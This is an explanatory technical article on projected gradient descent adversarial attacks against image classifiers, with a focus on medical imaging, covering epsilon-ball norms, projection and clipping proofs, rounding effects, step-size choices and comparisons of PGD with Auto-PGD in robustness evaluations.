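# Projected gradient attacks on medical images: what the epsilon bound guarantees and what it does not

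## What is an adversarial image, and what is an epsilon-ball?

An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a computer model give a wrong output. The alteration usually makes each pixel only slightly lighter or darker, so a person comparing the two versions may see no difference. Researchers make such images to find out how easily models fail, including medical models that diagnose skin lesions, detect diabetic eye disease or outline tumours. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for making them, changes the image in many small steps and after each step pulls the result back to within a fixed distance, epsilon (ε), of the original. Epsilon limits how far the pixel values can move. The algorithm alone does not determine whether epsilon also limits what a radiologist would notice or what the image shows about the patient.

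### Images, losses and two gradients

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with several per pixel for a colour image. Many programs divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, is a list of 50,176 numbers, or a point in a space of 50,176 dimensions.

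A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its output depends on the image and on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 as that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

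A gradient lists, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. During training, developers hold the images fixed and use the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the same loss, using its gradient with respect to the pixels. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, describes training as the search for a good set of weights and the attack as the search for a nasty image. Backpropagation, the standard routine for training neural networks, computes both gradients, so anyone with a copy of the model can get the pixel gradient with little computation.

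### Three ways to measure a change

The perturbation, written δ, is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. A norm measures its size as a single number. If the pixels of a three-pixel image change from (100, 120, 50) to (103, 116, 50), the perturbation is (3, −4, 0), and its size depends on which norm is used.

| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, −4, 0) | Shape of the ball for three pixels |
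|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any pixel | 4 | cube |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 5 | sphere |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 7 | octahedron |

The epsilon-ball is the set of all images whose distance from the original, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. With ε = 4, the altered image above is in the L-infinity ball, on its surface, and outside the other two balls.

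Most of the medical literature uses the L-infinity ball, which allows every pixel to change by up to ε at the same time. A perturbation that changes each of 50,176 pixels by ε has an L-infinity norm of ε but an L2 norm of 224ε. A value of ε therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale, since 8 grey levels out of 255 equals about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) stress-tests small networks on seven medical image datasets, using ε values from 1/255 to 8/255.

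### The attack as a constrained problem

With these pieces the attack is a short piece of mathematics. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write it for medical images as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. In words: among all perturbations of norm at most ε, find the one that makes the loss as large as possible. In practice the attacker also keeps every pixel within the valid range, since a value of −3 or 260 is not a grey level.

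Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead looked for the smallest L2 change that makes a model output a chosen label, so the distance was a result of the search. When ε is fixed, the tester chooses the maximum distance in advance, and the search may return an image that the model still classifies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues point this out but still call every image their methods produce "adversarial", whereas Dong and colleagues' definition requires a wrong output.

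A deep network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has a great many separate peaks inside the ball, and attackers normally settle for a high one without knowing whether it is the highest.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss by a straight-line version of itself. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the original image. For a small δ,

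$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Under the L-infinity limit each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the other pixels do, and so each term can be maximised separately. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; where it is negative, −ε. The solution is

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

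and it raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. No other perturbation in the ball does better, because no single term can exceed ε|gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It solves the linearised problem exactly and the real one only approximately.

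The best perturbation depends on the norm. Suppose the slopes of the loss for three pixels are (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) and ε is 4. Under L-infinity, the best perturbation is (4, −4, 4), which raises the linearised loss by 0.32. Under L2, the best perturbation points along the gradient, about (3.7, −1.5, 0.7), and raises it by 0.22. Under L1, the best perturbation changes only the steepest pixel, (4, 0, 0), and raises it by 0.20. FGSM takes the L-infinity solution, so it ignores the size of each slope and uses only its sign. It changes a pixel that hardly affects the output as much as the one that affects it most, even in the empty background of a scan, wherever the slope is not exactly zero.

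Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a closely related one-step gradient attack on CT images with ε = 0.01 made a model misclassify a target that it had identified correctly, without visibly changing the image. Larger values of ε visibly degraded the image.

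### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how a change of 1% of the grey scale can overturn a diagnosis. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the FGSM perturbation shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

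With 50,176 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the attack shifts the total by about 5, because the sign of each pixel's change matches the sign of its weight. In a logistic model, which converts the total into a probability, a shift of 5 can raise the probability of disease from 8% to 92%. With random signs, changes of the same size would mostly cancel in the total, and the typical shift would be about 0.02 if the weights are of similar magnitude.

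Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this model because it is linear. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They justified so large an ε by noting that each pixel in these digits means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the result. The same ε would be hard to justify for a scan in which the finding depends on faint differences of grey. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes, also on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation equal to the full grey range left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

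In the linear case, a changed prediction is the model's error only if the correct answer stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) compares the model's dividing line between two classes with the true one, and finds that adversarial examples exist when an image lies farther from the true line than from the model's. A perturbation can then cross the model's line without crossing the true one. If the image is close to the true line, as in a clinically borderline case, the same perturbation might also change the correct answer.

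It is less clear how well the linear account applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that once an image moves far enough in the right direction, the output stays wrong over a wide range. This conflicts with Szegedy and colleagues' view of adversarial images as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found harmful perturbations that run partly against the gradient, which a purely linear model would not allow. Dong and colleagues describe a later explanation that attributes the problem to the data, in which models learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can disrupt.

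### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD both use the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target, without needing the target's weights.

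Transfer attacks succeed often enough to be a concern, but their success rate varies widely between models. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool each of six small classifiers of handwritten digits until it got every image wrong, then tested those images on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Even between two networks that differed only in width, the rate was 20% in one direction and 7% in the other. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for MRI scans of brain tumours. Networks based on ResNeXt, a standard image architecture, withstood attacks computed on other models comparatively well, while attacks computed on them transferred poorly. A model may therefore withstand a transfer attack because of which substitute model was used to compute it.

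Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label to produce any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a particular wrong label to produce that label. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because their classifier had so many categories that an untargeted attack might only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. When a model has just two outputs, such as "disease" and "no disease", the two aims are the same.

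### AUC

Attack papers commonly report a success rate, which *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes as still a primary measure in the field. Medical papers often report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of diseased people the model flags against the share of healthy people it flags, for every possible cut-off on the model's score. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

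Suppose three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The diseased patient scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Values well below 0.5 are rare in ordinary testing but common under attack, because the attacker knows the correct labels and pushes each score the wrong way. If every diseased score falls by 0.4 and every healthy score rises by 0.4, no pair remains in the right order and the AUC is 0.

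If an attack lowered all six scores by the same amount, their order and the AUC would not change, but at a fixed cut-off some diseased patients would now be classified as healthy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUC as essential, together with a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and a measure of clinical usefulness.

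### From 2013 to 2017

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters as early as 2004, but the work that led to PGD began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image classifiers fail in the same way and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their search for these images was slow, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced it to a single step. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues repeated that step many times at a smaller size, clipping the pixels back into the ball each time, and showed that many of the resulting images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues described existing attacks as attempts to solve one constrained optimization problem, ran PGD from many random starting points in the ball, and trained networks on the images it produced. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity and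 used the L-infinity ball as a natural, previously studied choice, but added that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research".

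## How does projection keep every pixel within epsilon of the original?

PGD repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and applies a projection after each step. If the step has moved the image outside the epsilon-ball, the projection replaces it with the nearest image inside the ball. Because the projection comes after the step, the bound holds whatever the step's size and direction.

### The algorithm

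The attack uses a model f, an original image x with correct label y, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is the radius of an L-infinity ball centered on x.

1. Start: set x₀ to the original image, or to a random valid image in the ball around it.
2. Step: compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image xₜ, and set u = xₜ + α sign(g).
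3. Project: replace u by the nearest image in the ball of radius ε around the original x.
4. Clip: set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.

Kurakin and colleagues started from the original image, while Mądry and colleagues started from uniformly random points in the epsilon ball. The method's name includes "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as gradient ascent on the loss.

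Kurakin and colleagues wrote steps 3 and 4 as one formula, in grey levels from 0 to 255:

$$x_{t+1,i} = \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; u_i\}\}$$

Here xᵢ, without a step number, is pixel i of the original. They moved each pixel by one grey level per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 8 that gives 10 steps, two more than it takes to change a pixel by the full ε.

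For an L2 ball, step 2 moves along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. Attackers fix the step length because the raw gradient at the original image is typically too small to make efficient progress (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*).

### Why the bound holds

Write B for the epsilon-ball around the original image x. The projection of an image u is

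$$P_B(u) = \arg\min_{z \in B} \|z-u\|_2^2 ,$$

the member of B nearest to u. The minimum runs over members of B only, so the answer is a member of B, and its distance from x is at most ε. That is the whole proof for step 3. It makes no assumption about u, so it holds for any model, any step size and any number of steps. If a programming error produced a meaningless gradient, the attack would probably fail, but its images would still lie in the ball.

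Step 4 changes the image after the projection. The original pixel xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so lowering a value above 1 to 1, or raising a negative value to 0, brings it closer to xᵢ. No pixel's change grows, so none of the three norms can increase.

Without projection, each step could move a pixel by α, so after T steps the pixel might be Tα from its original value, or ε + Tα with a random start. If α = 0.01 and T = 40, a pixel whose gradient sign never changes would move by 0.4, which is two-fifths of the range from black to white.

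The ball must also stay centred on the original image. If a program overwrites the original with the altered image after each step, it measures ε from the previous image instead. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, every step then stays inside the ball, so the projection does nothing and 40 steps can again move a pixel 0.4 from its original value.

The last projection keeps the finished image within ε of the original, even if many of the intermediate images were outside that bound. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) describe an attack on the L1 ball that spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε, projecting onto the smaller ball at each change. They start with larger balls because the points of highest loss most likely lie on the low-dimensional faces of the allowed set (its edges and corners). A search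 confined to the set can take many steps to find these points, but they lie in the interior of a larger ball.

### Three balls, three projections

In all three cases, "nearest" means nearest in Euclidean distance, and the norm determines only the shape of the ball. Perturbations are easier to work with than images, so let v = u − x be the perturbation after the step. Projection then finds the δ nearest to v among those with norm at most ε.

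For L-infinity, the squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the program can minimise each term by itself. It does this by clipping vᵢ to the nearest number in the interval from −ε to ε, which is vᵢ itself if it already lies there and otherwise the nearer endpoint.

For L2, suppose v is longer than ε. Any δ in the ball has length at most ε, so by the triangle inequality it lies at least ‖v‖ − ε from v. The vector v shrunk to length ε lies at exactly that distance, so no point of the ball is nearer. The projection is

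$$P(v) = \epsilon\,\frac{v}{\max(\epsilon, \|v\|_2)} ,$$

where the maximum leaves v alone if it is already short enough. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. With ε = 0.1 the formula multiplies it by 0.2 and gives (0.06, 0.08).

The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, which ties the pixels together. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) handles this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price per unit of change. For each pixel the program then minimises

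$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda|\delta_i| .$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the size of every change shrinks by λ, stopping at zero. λ must be chosen so that the shrunken sizes add up to ε. Maini and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the changes by size, works out how many will stay nonzero, and divides the excess over ε equally among those. For (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.4, two changes stay nonzero. Their original sizes add up to 0.8, an excess of 0.4, so each shrinks by 0.2 and the result is (0.3, −0.1, 0).

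The same perturbation and the same ε lead to three different results:

| Norm | Projection | (0.3, 0.4) with ε = 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | clip each change to between −ε and ε | (0.1, 0.1) |
| L2 | rescale the whole perturbation | (0.06, 0.08) |
| L1 | shrink all changes equally, stopping at zero | (0, 0.1) |

Rescaling makes the perturbation fainter but keeps its pattern. Clipping reduces the larger changes to a common size, and thresholding removes the small ones.

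For most other measures of distance, nobody has such a formula for projection. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out that existing PGD methods do not apply to these measures, and they built a different solver for them. Some of these measures approximate human perception by comparing the features a neural network extracts from each image. The set of images within a given distance can then have a complicated, non-convex shape. Researchers use the usual norms at least partly because projection is easy to compute for them.

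### Staying between black and white

A valid image must lie in the ball and have every pixel between 0 and 1. The ideal projection finds the nearest image that meets both conditions. PGD as listed above enforces them one after the other, and whether that gives the same image depends on the norm.

Under an L-infinity bound, each pixel must stay within ε of its original value xᵢ and within the valid range of 0 to 1, so pixel i can take values from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the ε-ball and to the pixel range, in either order, gives the same result as clipping once to this combined interval. Both intervals contain xᵢ, so they overlap, and clipping a number to two overlapping intervals in turn always gives the point in the overlap nearest to that number.

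For L2, either order always gives a valid image, but usually not the nearest one. With original pixel values (0.50, 0.98), ε = 0.1, and the same proposed perturbation (0.3, 0.4), the second pixel can rise by only 0.02 before it is white.

| Method | Perturbation | L2 norm | Distance from (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip to the range | (0.060, 0.020) | 0.063 | 0.449 |
| Clip to the range, then rescale | (0.100, 0.007) | 0.100 | 0.441 |
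| Exact projection | (0.098, 0.020) | 0.100 | 0.430 |

Rescaling before clipping leaves more than a third of the change allowed by ε unused, because it assigns most of that change to a pixel that cannot move that far. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first is a much better approximation in practice, and AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, clips first. Other descriptions of L2 PGD put rescaling first, so two programs with the same name and ε may search slightly differently.

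The gap is widest for L1. Croce and Hein prove that clipping after the L1 projection never gives a point farther from the original in L1 distance than the exact projection does, and often gives a closer one. For example, if the original values are (0.5, 0.9), the proposed perturbation is (0.3, 0.6) and ε = 0.5, the L1 projection thresholds the perturbation to (0.1, 0.4). Clipping to [0, 1] then cuts the second change to 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Clipping alone would have given (0.3, 0.1), whose total of 0.4 is already within ε, so the two-stage version reduced the first pixel's change by 0.2 unnecessarily.

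Croce and Hein describe parts of the allowed set as hidden from such an attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the exact projection gave a stronger attack in almost all their comparisons, and it takes essentially the same time. The pixel range matters more for L1 attacks because their ε is large. A typical L1 ε on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to move a dozen values from minimum to maximum, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also uses a joint projection, with an added cap on each pixel, and includes a check that the projection does not change an image that already meets the conditions.

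Maini and colleagues found a related problem with the L1 step itself, which changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient. If that pixel is already white and the step would brighten it, the attack can get stuck repeating a step that has no effect. They restricted the step to pixels whose values can still change in the required direction.

These approximations all keep the perturbation within the bound, but they weaken the attack, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein concluded that earlier work had overestimated the L1 robustness of its models.

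### Two steps by hand

Suppose three pixels have the values 0.50, 0.02 and 0.98, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. The attack starts from the original image and takes two steps, with gradient signs (+, −, +) at both.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ball around the original | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| After the first step | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
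| After projection and clipping | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After the second step | 0.54 | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| After projection onto the ball | 0.53 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| After clipping to the range | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first step needs no correction. The second moves all three pixels more than epsilon from their original values. Projection brings each one back to exactly epsilon away, and clipping then sets the darkest pixel to black and the brightest to white. The final perturbation is (0.03, −0.02, 0.02).

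A third step with the same signs would produce the same image. If pixel 1's sign turned negative, it would move back to 0.51. Pixel 2 can fall by only 0.02 but can rise by the full 0.03. A pixel that starts at exactly 0, as in the empty background of many scans, can only get brighter.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

The program computes pixel values as decimals, but an image file stores them as whole grey levels. Saving the image therefore changes it again after the last projection, and the proof above does not cover this change.

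Under an L-infinity bound, rounding each pixel to a whole grey level keeps it within ε of the original if the original has whole grey levels and ε is a whole number of levels, such as 8/255. The lowest and highest values each pixel may take are then whole levels too, and rounding never moves a number past a whole number.

If ε falls between two levels, rounding pixels to whole levels can break the bound. On an 8-bit scale, ε = 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel at the upper limit rounds from +7.65 to +8 levels, a change of 0.0314. The excess is at most half a level, but it makes the claim "no pixel changed by more than 0.03" false. Truncation can also break the bound, because it rounds fractional pixel values down and so moves a pixel at −7.65 to −8. Lowering ε to 7 levels before the attack prevents this, as does rounding each pixel towards its original value. Kurakin and colleagues avoided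 the problem by using whole-number pixels, a step of one level and a whole-number ε, which keep every pixel value whole throughout the attack.

An L2 bound gives no such guarantee, because many small roundings add up. If each of 50,176 pixels has changed by 0.6 of a level, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 134 levels. Rounding to the nearest level makes each change 1 level and raises the norm to 224. If each change were 0.4 of a level, rounding would erase the perturbation.

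Rounding can therefore also undo an attack. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down, so that rounding helps the attack. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) tested when to round, using their own attack, which looks for small L2 perturbations of photographs. After 20 steps, the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 1.44 with rounding only at the end and 0.41 with rounding after every step. Every image fooled the model in both cases. When the program rounds early, later steps can compensate for the damage.

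### A cap, and usually a cap the attack reaches

When PGD fools a model at ε = 8/255, that does not show the model needed that much change to be fooled. The loss has no term for distance, and the projection leaves any image inside the ball unchanged, so nothing in the algorithm shrinks a perturbation below the cap.

The steps tend to push pixels all the way to the epsilon limit. A pixel whose gradient sign stays the same moves by α at each step until it reaches the limit. After that, each step moves it past the limit and projection moves it back. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attack as usually moving along the boundary of the ball, and Zhang and colleagues describe the L2 version the same way.

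Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when an L-infinity attack fails, the image often ends up alternating between the same few points on the boundary. In their two-dimensional illustration, the nearest image that would fool the model lies just outside the ball, and the steps jump back and forth on either side of it. They saw no such cycles in the interior, and suspect the reason is that a ball in so many dimensions has most of its volume near its surface. For an image of 50,176 pixels, for example, the share of the L-infinity ball in which every pixel changes by at most 99% of its limit is 0.99 to the power 50,176, or about 10⁻²¹⁹.

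An image is on the L-infinity boundary as soon as one pixel has changed by ε. Other pixels can end up changed by much less than ε if their gradient sign keeps flipping or they reach pure black or white.

A change smaller than ε is often enough to make the model misclassify an image. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4. The median number of steps needed was three. Starting from the original image, three such steps change no pixel by more than three-quarters of ε. But the standard PGD routines in three common software libraries run every step they are set to run, even after the model has misclassified the image, so the image they return may well contain pixels changed by the full ε. A successful attack at ε therefore shows only that the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is no larger than ε.

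### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Minimum-norm attacks, like the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues, minimise the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, subject to the model being wrong. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe as minimising the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus λ times a loss term that falls to zero once the model is wrong by a set margin. If λ is too small, the attack may fail, and if it is large, the image moves back and forth across the boundary between the classes, so the program tries several values, which is slow. The attack uses no epsilon ball or projection, and an S-shaped function keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) does use a projection, but onto a flat approximation of the boundary between the classes.

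Zhang and colleagues compared the two families of attack on 1,000 photographs, allowing about 100 gradient computations per run. For PGD, they tried several values of ε and kept the smallest perturbation that worked on each image. The average perturbation size was 1.85 for L2 PGD, 1.70 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.28 for their own minimum-norm attack. Even with ε chosen per image, PGD's perturbations were on average more than six times as large as the minimum-norm attack's. All three attacks fooled the model on every photograph it had classified correctly. Carlini–Wagner usually needs more steps than this test allowed to do well.

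## How do step size and the number of steps change what the attack finds?

Projection limits how far PGD can move an image, while the step size α and the number of steps T determine which images within that limit the attack tries. A poor choice of α and T cannot break the epsilon bound, but it can make the attack miss adversarial images. Testers want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within epsilon. They cannot try them all, so they report the accuracy that remains after an attack. That figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak search leaves it too high.

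### The steepest direction

Each PGD step solves FGSM's linearised problem again, at the current image and with α in place of ε. If g is the gradient there, the steepest-ascent move, as Maini and colleagues write it, is

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\| \le \alpha} v \cdot g .$$

For the L-infinity norm, the best step is again the sign step, α sign(g). For L2, v·g is the product of the lengths of v and g and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when v points along the gradient, so the best step is α g/‖g‖₂. Each step follows the steepest direction under its own norm. For a gradient of (0.05, −0.02, 0.01), the sign step (α, −α, α) points about 33 degrees away from the gradient.

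Both moves discard the length of the gradient. Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a peak because the slopes flatten there, but a sign step of two grey levels still moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by two levels. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by +5 levels. Starting from the original, the pixel moves to +2, +4 and +6, then alternates between +4 and +6 without reaching +5. A smaller step size α would bring it closer but require more steps.

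### Step sizes for an epsilon of 8/255

With ε = 8/255, each pixel's value can change by up to 8 grey levels in either direction. The table gives the number of steps a pixel needs to reach that limit if the sign of its gradient never changes.

| Step size in grey levels | From the original to the limit | From one limit to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ε/10) | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 2 (ε/4) | 4 steps | 8 steps |
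| 4 (ε/2) | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 8 (ε) | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 16 (2ε) | 1 step | 1 step |

If the number of steps T times the step size α is less than ε, an attack that starts from the original image cannot use the whole budget. Five steps of one level change no pixel by more than 5 levels, so a tester who reports ε = 8/255 has searched only the ball of radius 5/255. A random start puts some pixels near the limit they need to reach, but others may start at the opposite limit and have to cross the full 16 levels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, note that 12 steps of ε/6 are enough to reach the surface of the ball from any start. When they trained models against attacks of 10 to 40 such steps, the steps beyond 10 made the models little or no more robust.

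Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against an attack that took seven steps of two levels each, so it could move a pixel at most 14 levels. A pixel that starts at a random point in its allowed range and always moves the same way has a seven in eight chance of reaching its limit. When they tested the network with 20 steps of the same size, its accuracy under attack was 45.8%, down from 50.0% with seven steps.

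An attack that can reach the ε limit may still search poorly, because gradient signs change along the way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for robustness tests, says the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size α. It recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate does not rise.

At the other extreme, a step of 2ε or more carries a pixel from anywhere in its interval to or past the limit on the other side. After projection, every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore sits exactly at +ε or −ε, except where clipping to black or white stops it short. The update reduces to

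$$\delta_{t+1} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_t) ,$$

which is FGSM repeated, with the gradient taken at the latest image and the change always measured from the original. The attack jumps between corners of the cube and never examines its interior after the first step.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of defended models. On a released CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the attacks left accuracies of 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5% respectively, so the largest step was the weakest. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, the largest step was the strongest, with accuracies of 17.0%, 13.8% and 4.4%. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as an "informed random search". They think it works better where a defence has distorted the loss so much that following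 the gradient closely no longer helps. No single step size is best for every model, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also notes.

### Cycles

Unless the model or the attack includes randomness, each PGD image depends only on the one before it. With ε = 8 and α = 2 levels, a pixel that starts at its original value, well away from black and white, can take only nine values, from 8 levels below the original to 8 above in steps of two. The number of possible images is therefore finite, so a long enough run must return to one it has already visited. But with nine possible values for each of 50,176 pixels, there are too many possible images for this argument alone to give a useful limit on how many steps that takes.

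In practice, the attack repeats an image much sooner, because projection holds a pixel at its limit as long as its slope keeps the same sign. Once most pixels are stuck, only those whose slopes change sign still move. If one pixel has a negative slope at +8 and a positive slope at +6, and the rest stay at their limits, the attack alternates between two images forever.

Doldo and colleagues stop failed attacks early by detecting when a perturbation recurs. After every step, their program records a hash, a short number computed from the perturbation. Once a perturbation recurs, the attack is in a loop, and every later image will repeat an earlier one. None of those earlier images fooled the model, because the program would have stopped if one had. Stopping early therefore doesn't change whether the attack succeeds on that image.

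They tested 12 defended models with α = ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. The accuracies matched those of ordinary PGD exactly, while gradient computations fell by 1.7% to 96%. For one ImageNet model, they fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. On eight of the models, failed attacks stopped after a median of 33 to 88 steps. On two others, the median was the full 1,000, so most of those runs never repeated an image.

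The median successful attack took two or three steps on every defended model, in line with the three steps Doldo and colleagues needed for an undefended ResNet-50. Nearly all the computation in a test with a high step limit therefore goes to images on which the attack fails.

### Auto-PGD and a dispute over its strength

Another remedy is to shrink the step size during the run, as Auto-PGD does. Croce and Hein designed it to explore the ball with large steps first and then refine the best image so far. It starts with α = 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since that check. It then returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

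The user chooses only the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If ε is 8 levels and the step size is halved at every check, it falls from 16 levels to about 0.06 after the last one.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 models. Using the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Its average advantage was small. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 54.0% on average, while the best fixed-step version, which used α = ε/4 and momentum, reduced it to 54.8%.

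Doldo and colleagues concluded the opposite, that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. Both teams tested the same CIFAR-10 model, by Carmon and colleagues, with ε = 8/255, the cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image.

| Accuracy left by the attack | Croce and Hein | Doldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with α = ε/4 | 61.86% | 62.02% |
| Auto-PGD | 61.47% | 69.35% |

The PGD results nearly agree, so the dispute is about Auto-PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, even a single Auto-PGD run of 100 steps left only 61.74% accuracy. In Doldo and colleagues' tests, Auto-PGD was 7 to 12 points weaker than PGD on four of the seven models, but within about one point of it on the other three. The disagreement therefore seems more likely to come from how the two teams ran Auto-PGD than from a weakness of shrinking steps, though neither paper confirms this. In Croce and Hein's results, using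 a fixed step of ε/4 makes the attack only slightly weaker on this model.

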